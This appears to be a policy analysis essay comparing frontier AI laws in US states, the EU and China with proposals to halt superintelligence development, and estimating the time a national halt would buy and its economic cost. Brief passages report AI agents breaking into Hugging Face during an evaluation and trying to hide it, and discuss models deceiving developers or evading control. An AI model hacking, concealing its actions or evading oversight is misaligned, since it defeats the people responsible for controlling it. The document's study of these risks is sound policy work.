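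ControlAI wants more than this, though it has been inconsistent about whether countries should act alone. Its campaign plan lists automated AI research among the precursors that countries should prohibit in national law now. But in its April 2026 essay against data-centre bans, it warned that unilaterally banning any precursor would hurt the United States. That essay was mainly about chips and existing AI systems, which have many other uses. Automated AI research may deserve different treatment because it leads more directly to superintelligence, but it would also give countries that permit it an advantage over countries that ban it.

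## How much of this do existing AI laws already do?

Developers of frontier models already face laws meant to address catastrophic risks. The European Union's AI Act has applied to them since August 2025 and California's law since January 2026. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027. China has regulated public chatbots since 2023. These laws mostly require companies to describe their own risks and precautions, though the EU and China can also take a model off their markets. The table compares these laws with the four first-phase measures, and its last column shows whether officials can stop a model.

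| Law | Ban on superintelligence | Licence for large training runs | Compute register | Ban on AI improving AI | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | No; notice to the Commission above 10^25 FLOP | No | No | Yes, on the EU market |
| California, SB 53 | No | No | No | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | No; developers above 10^26 FLOP must file a statement | No | No | No |
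| Illinois, SB 315 | No | No; same filing duty as New York | No | No | No |
| China's generative AI rules | No | No; filing before public release | No | No | Yes, for public services |

### The American state laws

The three state laws share most of their wording. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same threshold. Lawyers disagree about the laws' combined effect. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an emerging patchwork of state rules, whereas Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the states have in effect set a national standard.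 The second view fits the texts better, because a developer that met all of Illinois's requirements would have little left to do in the other two states.

The heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and the incident involves a model that helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. Laws in three states therefore already cover loss of control.

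California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result. Developers must also report a catastrophe, or a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls. The deception counts only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

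A company's lawyers could reasonably argue that the law did not require a report when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because the agents injured nobody and were in an evaluation that prompted them to hack. A regulator could reply that the evaluation was designed to elicit hacking, but not the attempts to hide it.

Illinois adds an annual audit from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no equivalent. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and cannot be paid according to the result. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. But the auditor only checks whether the company met the act's requirements and followed its own framework, so a company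 whose framework allowed a reckless training run could pass.

The fines are small. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, and the other two states can fine up to $3 million for violations after the first. For the smallest company in the "large" category, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

### Europe's power over models on the market

The EU's AI Act (2024) gives officials power over the model itself. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. A model trained with as much compute as GPT-4 would be above the European threshold but below the American one. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against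 theft.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, which would worry it far more than the American fines.

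A recall removes a model only from the European market. The company could keep using it internally or sell it in the United States. Article 2 of the EU AI Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Article 55 requires developers to mitigate systemic risks that may stem from development, but it leaves the choice of precautions largely to them.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in 2025, comes closer to a halt. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. However, signing is voluntary, Meta refused to sign, and each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

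### China's filing and labelling rules

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment, and the provider must file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, filing works much like a licence to release the service. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks to check, and most of them concern content, such as political subversion, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content, visibly and in the file's metadata.

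Officials can suspend the service if a provider refuses to correct a violation or if the violation is serious. China therefore has a working system for checking models before release, which the American states lack. But the Interim Measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public, and contain no compute threshold, so a laboratory could train a far more capable model without filing anything under them.

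### Does any of these laws forbid building a more capable model?

None of them does, although two provisions come close.

Under New York's RAISE Act, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. SB 315 sets the same rule for Illinois. The requirement differs from a safety licence because the statement mainly covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and neither act gives officials grounds for refusing a statement because the model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

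The other provision depends on the company's own promises. If a developer's framework commits it to stop training once a model can carry out a particular kind of cyberattack, it would break the law in all three states by carrying on (in Illinois, from 2028). The state laws therefore give voluntary pauses some legal force. But the developer can change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The fines are also too low to deter a company that expects to earn billions from the model.

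All five regimes have a larger gap. Their main duties depend on a company selling something, so the company most directly pursuing what halt plans would forbid could have the fewest duties. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, announced that year that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. A company that kept to such a plan might have no revenue, in which case the American states would not treat it as a large developer. It would also have no model on the European market and no public service in China.

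Unlike the British superintelligence bill, most of these rules do not cover government projects. The EU's act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the state laws exclude lawful federal activity from their definition of catastrophic risk.

### What a halt could build on

The American thresholds include compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer could not stay under the limit by moving work out of pre-training. They do not clearly count the compute an older model uses to write training data. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consider whether outsiders could verify them. The department can only advise, so the legislature would have to change the thresholds.

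New York may have the most useful institution. Its law creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, and makes large developers pay for it. The office can make rules and add reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency. Its existing powers would probably let it require advance notice of large training runs, which would create something like Aguirre's database of runs, but they would not let it refuse permission for a run.

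The reports on internal use are a possible starting point for regulating recursive self-improvement, since AI systems that do research are used inside the company. The state laws already require developers to explain how they manage the risk that an internal model will circumvent oversight. They do not require developers to report how much of the research AI systems do or who approves it. California and Illinois have special protections for whistle-blowers, but only for employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed that nobody was reading the AI agents' research plans might have to rely on general whistle-blower law.

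American export controls come closest to a compute register, at least for chips that go abroad. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that licensing records showed approval for nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent, though none had shipped by then. In November, the Commerce Department addressed a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. The licensing records identify foreign buyers, so they would not help officials find an American company's training run.

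The Commerce Department has also used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). If so, the federal government has more power over released models than the state laws suggest, though export law was not designed to stop a company from training models domestically.

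### Shutdown powers and voluntary promises

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after an incident. Companies would have to preserve evidence such as model weights. A company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

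The bill would probably not have covered the breach that prompted it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), an incident counts only if it happens outside structured testing, and the bill covers only systems offered to third parties. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill also applies only to systems with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so it would not cover a developer with no product. It was still in committee on 26 November. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the newly elected members take office in January, when unfinished bills lapse.

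Senator John Kennedy opposes giving any government control of a kill switch and would leave it to the companies. FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026) reported that Bill Gates called a kill switch "not enough" and preferred continuous automated monitoring. Gates's objection seems stronger, because officials have to notice a problem before they can order a shutdown.

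The emergency shutdown amendment that Sobel proposed in Britain would let ministers order data centres to shut down as a last resort in an AI security or operational emergency, according to ControlAI, which worked on it with him. More than ten MPs supported it. Closing a data centre stops training as well as use, so this power could apply to an unreleased model. But a government could use it only in an emergency, not simply because a model was becoming more capable.

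The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has less force than any of these laws because it is not legally enforceable. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that the signatories included Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. After the November elections, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) still described the administration as relying on voluntary commitments. The two superintelligence bills were in committee.

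### Will federal law override the states?

Federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides state law, could determine how far states can regulate AI. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

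Congress clearly has that authority. In June 2026, a draft bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a three-year freeze on state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their narrower FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, covers developers that train models above 10^26 FLOP. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers to disclose risks, report incidents or hire outside auditors. A state ban on large training runs would be none of these, so it might survive, though a court could still find that it conflicted with the federal scheme.

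On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would reverse the bill's effect by making the federal rules a minimum, overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in place. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that Trahan had not released the full text. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which improves the rewrite's chances.

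Companies have a reasonable case for a single standard. In Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, argued that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. This objection is weaker against the three frontier laws, which exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue from their main duties. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, told the same panel that three years is "a lifetime in AI".

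### First step or substitute?

A supporter of a halt could see these laws as a first step. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that more legislation may be needed if smaller companies' models become dangerous. New York then shortened the reporting deadline and added a filing requirement, and Illinois added audits. If Trahan's rewrite passes, federal officials will start collecting information about recursive self-improvement, which the halt plans would ban. ControlAI supports the AI Kill Switch Act even though it would ban nothing.

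The sponsors of some of these measures, however, present them as an alternative to a halt. In MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*, Lieu agreed with the Republican Brett Guthrie that slowing development was not an option, and stressed that his bill would not prevent anyone from building a model. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". Lawmakers who believe they can switch off a dangerous system have less reason to forbid one. If the people who fear superintelligence are right, relying on a kill switch instead of a ban would be a mistake, because a kill switch is least likely to stop a system that can evade control.

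The political record does not fit the substitute theory well, at least for the transparency laws. If such laws protected the industry from something stricter, its allies should welcome them. But Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House told Utah's Senate it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, which would have required safety plans and incident reports, and that the bill died there. AI laws also do not always get stricter. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a version that, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, dropped many testing requirements.

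It is also unclear how much pressure for a halt there is to relieve. An NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues found that AI and data centres weighed heavily on how more than half of voters chose in November. But Landes reports that voters who backed data centre restrictions in local ballots worried mainly about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. A law about catastrophic risk would do little to satisfy those voters, and a ban on superintelligence might not do much more.

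Both readings could be right about different provisions. An office in New York that receives reports and can write rules would make a later licensing system easier to set up. With a federal shutdown power limited to products on sale, Congress might think it had dealt with the danger while companies continued to train more capable models.

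## What would a halt in one country achieve?

A national halt stops only work that the country's law covers. Its effect depends on how much frontier development takes place in that country and how soon developers elsewhere could continue from the same point. Nearly all frontier development takes place in the United States, so a halt there would stop the frontier from advancing for a while. A halt in China or Britain alone would leave the leading American companies free to continue.

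### Where frontier development takes place

AI chips are a good guide to where AI is developed because they are scarce and hard to move once installed. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The remaining 18% or so has gone to other countries.

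An older count that used a different method had similar results. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists about 500 large systems, drawn from company announcements and other public sources. The United States had about 75% of their total performance and China 15%, while Britain, Germany and Japan had marginal shares. The list covers only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, so China's fall from 15% to 10% between the two counts may come from the change of method rather than a real decline.

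Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate is roughly a third of China's total, which would therefore be about 2 million. Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026), estimates the world's stock at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so China would hold about 12%.

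The leading laboratories are even more concentrated than the chips. According to Epoch AI, American developers have built every model at the frontier since 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco. China's strongest developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists only two other countries where leading AI research takes place, France and Britain. Britain's claim rests largely on Google DeepMind, which is based in London but American-owned, and Epoch AI lists its models as American.

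The countries that supply the chips would have a slower effect. Neither Taiwan, through TSMC, nor the Netherlands, through ASML, can switch off chips already installed in the United States. But the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that growth continues, chips not yet sold will make up about 84% of all the computing power sold by two years from now (counting last year's sales as 1, all earlier sales add about 0.67 and the next two years add 2.5 + 6.25 = 8.75). A supplier that stopped selling would therefore barely affect today's frontier models but could greatly reduce the compute available for their successors.

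### How far the followers trail

Follower lag is how long the next country's best models take to match the leader's. Epoch AI measures this lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

Newer figures are lower, but they compare different things. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that open models, whose weights anyone can download, had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day in that period, Epoch found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better than the best open model available. This test is generous, because Epoch recalculated the scores from many random resamples of the benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it won in at least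 5% of them. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months.

Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, but the American company OpenAI has released an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and the Chinese company Alibaba sells access to Qwen3-Max without publishing its weights. China's best model may at times be better than the best open one, in which case the gap between the countries is smaller than four months. Two other problems would make the true gap larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public tests. Closed developers also keep some of their best models unreleased, and Epoch cannot score those.

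The British figure covers only hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests that Britain's AI Security Institute ran on two Chinese models. One test had 70 short tasks, and the other simulated whole computer networks that a model had to attack step by step. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier on the short tasks and one released nearly seven months earlier on the networks, which gives the published range of 4 to 7 months. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the main simulated network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best model for hacking even when it came out. DeepSeek's lag on that network was therefore longer than the published range.

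AISI warns against extending its results to other abilities. It also says they do not predict whether open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability it saw in two closed models in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives some support for this caution, since by October the best open model trailed by six to seven months on Epoch's index of hacking ability.

How close Moonshot's Kimi K3 appears to be to the leading American models depends heavily on the test. scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that K3 came out only seven days after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its benchmark results, taken at face value, suggest it had caught up. But when AISI and its American counterpart tested K3 on exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. A developer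 that trains heavily for well-known benchmarks can narrow the measured gap much faster than the real one.

### How much time an American halt would buy

Suppose that the United States halts and China does not. A simple model needs three quantities:

- *L* is the number of months China needs to reach the point where the Americans stopped.
- *D* is the number of months that separated the American frontier from superintelligence at the old pace of progress.
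- *s* is China's speed after it catches up, as a fraction of the old pace.

Without the halt, superintelligence arrives after *D* months. With it, China spends *L* months catching up and *D*/*s* months covering the remaining distance, so superintelligence arrives after

*L* + *D*/*s* months,

and the delay is *L* + *D*/*s* − *D*.

If *L* = 6, *D* = 24 and China keeps up the old pace (*s* = 1), superintelligence arrives after 6 + 24 = 30 months, a delay of six months. If China moves at half that pace (*s* = 0.5), superintelligence arrives after 6 + 48 = 54 months, a delay of 30 months. The next table gives the delay in months for other values, with *L* = 6 throughout.

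| Distance to superintelligence (*D*) | *s* = 1.25 | *s* = 1 | *s* = 0.75 | *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.8 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| 24 months | 1.2 | 6 | 14 | 30 |
| 60 months | −6 | 6 | 26 | 66 |

The rival's speed, *s*, matters more than the follower lag unless superintelligence is very close, although the lag gets most of the attention in this debate. With *D* = 24, doubling the lag from six months to 12 adds six months to the delay, whereas halving the rival's speed adds 24. If the rival is slower than the leader was, an early halt causes a much longer delay than a late one, because the rival has to cover more ground at the lower speed. With a rival at half speed, a government that halts when superintelligence is six months away gets 12 months of delay, compared with 66 months if it halts five years ahead.

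The negative figure in the table means that a halt could make superintelligence arrive sooner. For that to happen, the rival would have to go faster than the old leader, by at least a third when *D* is 24. That seems unlikely for China with its present chip supply, but it would be more plausible if American money, researchers and chips all went there.

### What sets the rival's speed

Nobody has observed *s*. Chinese developers have stayed within about 14 months of the Americans since 2023, so they must have advanced at a roughly similar pace. But the Americans were showing them what works during that time, and a halt would remove that help.

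China's shortage of chips is the strongest reason to expect a low *s*. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese producer, will make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that the share could fall to about 1% by 2028 without access to foreign memory chips. It estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of the necessary memory as China will make in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's. Chinese chips also have worse software, which Epoch AI describes as bug-prone and poorly documented. It expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips when they can get them.

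China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute than MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

American chip exports to China could raise *s* considerably. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), which argues for keeping the export controls, estimates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. A halt might increase the pressure to sell, because Nvidia would lose some of its American customers and look for buyers elsewhere. How much time a halt gains therefore depends partly on whether Washington keeps its export controls.

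However, a lack of chips doesn't necessarily mean slow progress. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. It estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 86 times as much, to train Grok 4, released six months earlier. The two models have nearly the same score on the Capabilities Index, 148 for Kimi and 147 for Grok. Epoch labels its Grok 4 estimate as speculative, but even if it were ten times too high, Kimi would have needed far less compute to reach the same level.

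One explanation is that a follower can copy the leader. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis describes a recurring cycle in which one leading laboratory makes an advance, then others work out how it was done, repeat it in their own models and close the gap. Distilling the leader's models speeds this up. China could still copy a halted leader's last models and published methods, which would help it through the *L* months of catching up. After that it would have to make its own advances, with much less compute for experiments. Kimi K3's poor result on the Chrome test is a small piece of evidence that copying works less well on the hardest tasks, and The Decoder's report raises distillation as a possible explanation for the result.

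Researchers who leave a halted country could make up for some of this. A scientist who knows why an unpublished experiment failed can save a new employer months of work, and export controls don't stop scientists from moving abroad. AI systems that do research could also raise *s*. Once China caught up, its developers would have models about as capable as those American companies now use for much of their own programming, though they would need chips to run them.

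If the United States kept its chip controls, a speed below 1 seems more likely than not. The evidence cannot show whether it would be 0.8 or 0.4. If superintelligence is 24 months away, the delay would be 12 months at a speed of 0.8 and 42 months at 0.4.

### Moving the work abroad

In the model, work could continue only in China, but an American company might move. Aguirre's objection that developers can avoid local prohibitions by changing location is strongest in this case. A relocated team would have no follower lag, since it would keep the knowledge it had at home. Its *L* would be the time needed to hire staff, obtain chips and start training, which could be shorter than six months for a company that already had a foreign office and data centre.

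Enough chips exist abroad to make this possible. If 18% of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents are outside the United States and China, they amount to about 3.1 million. A training run at Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP needs about 320,000 H100s for 90 days, or roughly a tenth of those chips. But the chips belong to many owners in many countries, and most are already in use. A company that wanted a tenth of them in one place would probably have to build a data centre.

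A US halt that also covered American companies' operations abroad would close off more computing power than one limited to US territory. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Congress could forbid them to host the banned work anywhere. It would be harder for Congress to stop their employees from joining foreign companies.

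Hardware controls might help. Aguirre describes chips that detect their location and shut down if moved to a forbidden place, and chips that connect only to other approved chips, which limits the size of a cluster. He argues that the relevant chips already have the features needed for a first version. But owners of chips already abroad would have to accept the change, and Huawei's chips would be unaffected.

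Developers can also move their computation abroad without moving anyone. Pilz and colleagues point out that a computing system's location does not determine who uses it, because many owners rent out capacity over the internet. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that American export controls generally allowed Chinese customers to rent capacity this way. A halt limited to computation on American soil would have the same weakness if American developers could rent foreign machines from California. The British superintelligence bill partly covers this case, because it applies when a substantial part of the work takes place in Britain, wherever the chips are.

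### What the model leaves out

In the model, the leader stays stopped, but a real American government would be under enormous pressure to resume as soon as China caught up. If it resumed at the old pace, the delay would be about *L*, however slow the rival would have been. The delay could be shorter still, because chip factories would have kept working. If sales kept doubling every nine months, the computing power sold each quarter would grow about 1.6-fold during a six-month pause, and developers could use the extra chips to make up some of the lost time. A halt that also limited data centre construction would reduce this rebound.

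A measured lag is also an imperfect stand-in for *L*. It is the time since American developers reached the Chinese developers' current capabilities, whereas *L* is the time Chinese developers will need to reach the Americans' current capabilities. If Chinese developers were limited to half their recent speed, a six-month lag would take them 12 months to close. Unreleased American models would also lengthen *L*, unless somebody stole their weights.

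*D* is unknown, and using a single number for it means assuming that progress is steady. Superintelligence might depend on one new idea, which a follower with little compute could find early or not at all. Progress might also have sped up without the halt, as AI systems took over more of the research. In that case a slower rival would fall further behind the path the Americans were on, and the halt would gain more time than the table suggests.

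The most important omission is what people would do with the time. Six months might be enough for emergency negotiations, and a halt's effect on China's willingness to negotiate could matter more than the delay itself. If nobody used the time, the halt might mainly change which country reached superintelligence first. Someone who thinks no government could control superintelligence can regard that as a modest gain, since everyone would have lived a little longer, but someone who thinks the first government to build it could control it would see a serious loss for the United States.

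### If China halted alone

A Chinese halt alone would barely change the date *D*, because the Americans are ahead. Any delay would come from American companies slowing down because they felt less pressure to race.

A Chinese halt would, however, make a later American halt more valuable. *L* is the distance to the nearest developer still working. If China had already stopped, that developer would be in France or some other country with less compute and experience, and its *s* would probably be lower too. Suppose the next follower trailed by 18 months and advanced at half speed. With *D* = 24, an American halt would then delay superintelligence by 18 + 48 − 24 = 42 months, compared with 30 when a half-speed China is still in the race. The difference would be much larger if China could otherwise match the old pace.

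If China stopped its developers from training stronger models, newcomers in other countries would also lose their best source of free models to build on. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was the best open model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability in October 2026. Copies of existing models would remain, because a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

### If Britain halted alone

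Britain has little compute, so a British ban would stop few large training runs. Its main direct effect would be on Google DeepMind, whose London researchers work on frontier models. ControlAI's draft bill would let a court consider who approves and funds a project, who allocates its staff and chips, and who sets its technical objectives. If London researchers designed a model and managed its training in an American data centre, the law would probably cover them.

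Google could comply by moving that work to California, because the draft does not cover projects carried out wholly abroad. Some researchers would refuse to move, and their teams would lose time while others learned their jobs. But the world reaches superintelligence when the first developer does, so delaying one company delays superintelligence only if that company was in front. Suppose Google would have reached it after 24 months and an American competitor after 26. If the move delayed Google by six months, the competitor would get there first, and the British ban would have delayed superintelligence by two months.

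Supporters of a British ban therefore rely mostly on indirect effects, above all ControlAI's claim that one country's commitment encourages others. There is some evidence that governments copy one another on AI, as they did with safety institutes and as New York and Illinois did with California's frontier AI law. But an institute that tests models doesn't restrict anyone, and the state laws mostly require disclosure. A prohibition requires a government to give something up, and none of these cases shows that other countries would follow such an example. The G20's principles against new AI regulators are evidence that they would not. If DeepMind moved its research to California and nothing else changed, other governments might well see the British ban as a reason not to pass their own.

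Besides setting an example, the draft bill would require the Home Secretary to seek a treaty, to convene or co-convene a ministerial meeting on the subject in each half of the year, and to report to Parliament annually on the risks abroad. The government would also have to prepare for a superintelligence built in another country and rehearse its response every six months. These duties are useful to a country that cannot stop the work on its own, and most of them would make sense even without a domestic ban. A superintelligence as the bill defines it could defeat the authorities, so the preparations would help mainly before a foreign project was finished.

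Britain's expertise is its most credible source of influence. A treaty would need inspectors who can assess what a model can do, and few governments have people with that experience. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes two years of government-led testing of leading models. The institute also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind and works with its American counterpart, including on a joint test of Kimi K3.

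Britain acquired this expertise without a ban, and a ban might put some of it at risk. AISI has so far tested many models with their developers' cooperation, and an American company might hesitate to share an unreleased model with a government that could treat the results as evidence of a crime. However, the bill's inspections would be good practice for verifying a treaty, though inspectors would have few frontier systems to practise on if DeepMind had moved its research abroad.

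## What would a halt cost the country that adopts it?

The United States has the most money at stake in a halt, but the cost to any country depends mostly on what the halt forbids. A country could ban larger training runs and let companies keep selling the models they have. It could also stop new data centres or, much more harshly, withdraw models that people already use.

### The sums at stake

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft pay for most of the American building boom. After their first-quarter results, they planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Amazon and Google then raised their plans, while Microsoft cut its own by $5 billion because suppliers were late. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the total at $720–740 billion after the third quarter.

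This is about 2.3% of American GDP, which is roughly $32 trillion. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that investment in American data centres will average about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than canals, railways or electrification took in their day. The projection assumes that developers finish 183 gigawatts of capacity by 2032.

The AI companies' own revenue is much smaller. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* reports, from the company's filing for a stock market listing, that Anthropic took in $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about $17 billion of it in the third quarter. The best figure for OpenAI comes from Axios, which cited unnamed sources putting its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in late September, although a mid-August report had said a little over $40 billion. Multiplying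 Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by four and adding the $70 billion for OpenAI gives about $138 billion a year, or 0.4% of GDP. The 2026 figures are unaudited.

### Why the investment figure overstates the loss

A country that stopped all this investment would lose less than 2.3% of its GDP, because much of the money buys imported chips and computers, which statisticians subtract when they calculate GDP. Menzie Chinn calculated in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that investment in computers and software added about as much to third-quarter growth as imports of computers and semiconductors took away. His comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which is mostly domestic work.

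GDP statistics subtract imports to cancel spending already counted as investment. An imported AI chip therefore adds roughly nothing to GDP in the quarter when it arrives, and a halt that kept it out would barely change that quarter's GDP. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* misreads this subtraction when it cites an estimate that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off third-quarter US growth and concludes that AI investment is holding the economy back.

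According to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*, the forecasting firm Capital Economics estimates that AI investment added about 0.3 percentage points to American growth in 2025 and will add about the same in 2026. A sudden stop would have a larger effect, because these growth figures count only the increase in investment, and a stop would remove all of it. The firm also estimates that a 10% annual fall in AI spending would take about 0.1% off growth. If the effect is proportional, a complete stop would cost about 1% of GDP.

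Some of the workers and money would go to other uses. Baker's *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026) notes that businesses in parts of the country cannot find construction workers, and that investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. IPM's *Data centers are now the largest financial bet in US history* (2026) reports that the annual value of new data centre construction has grown by $48 billion since 2024, while the annual value of new home construction has dropped by $29 billion. High interest rates probably explain part of the fall in housing. An electrician laid off from a site in rural Texas would need time to find work on houses, so a gradual stop would cost less than an abrupt one.

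The AI investment boom may slow even without a halt, and any investment that would have disappeared anyway is not a cost of the halt. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics told CBS News that current investment levels make sense only if the major AI companies earn about $2 trillion a year by the early 2030s, which he thinks is very unlikely.

Falling share prices, however, would add to the cost. Brown thinks the greatest drag from a slowdown could come from wealthy households that spend less when their AI shares fall. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft lost $900 billion of market value in a single day after their third-quarter results. Economists often assume that households cut their yearly spending by about three cents for each dollar of wealth they lose. On that assumption, the one-day fall would reduce spending by $27 billion, or less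 than 0.1% of GDP. If a halt caused a $10 trillion fall, spending would drop by $300 billion, or about 0.9% of GDP. Added to the lost investment, this would roughly cancel a normal year's growth.

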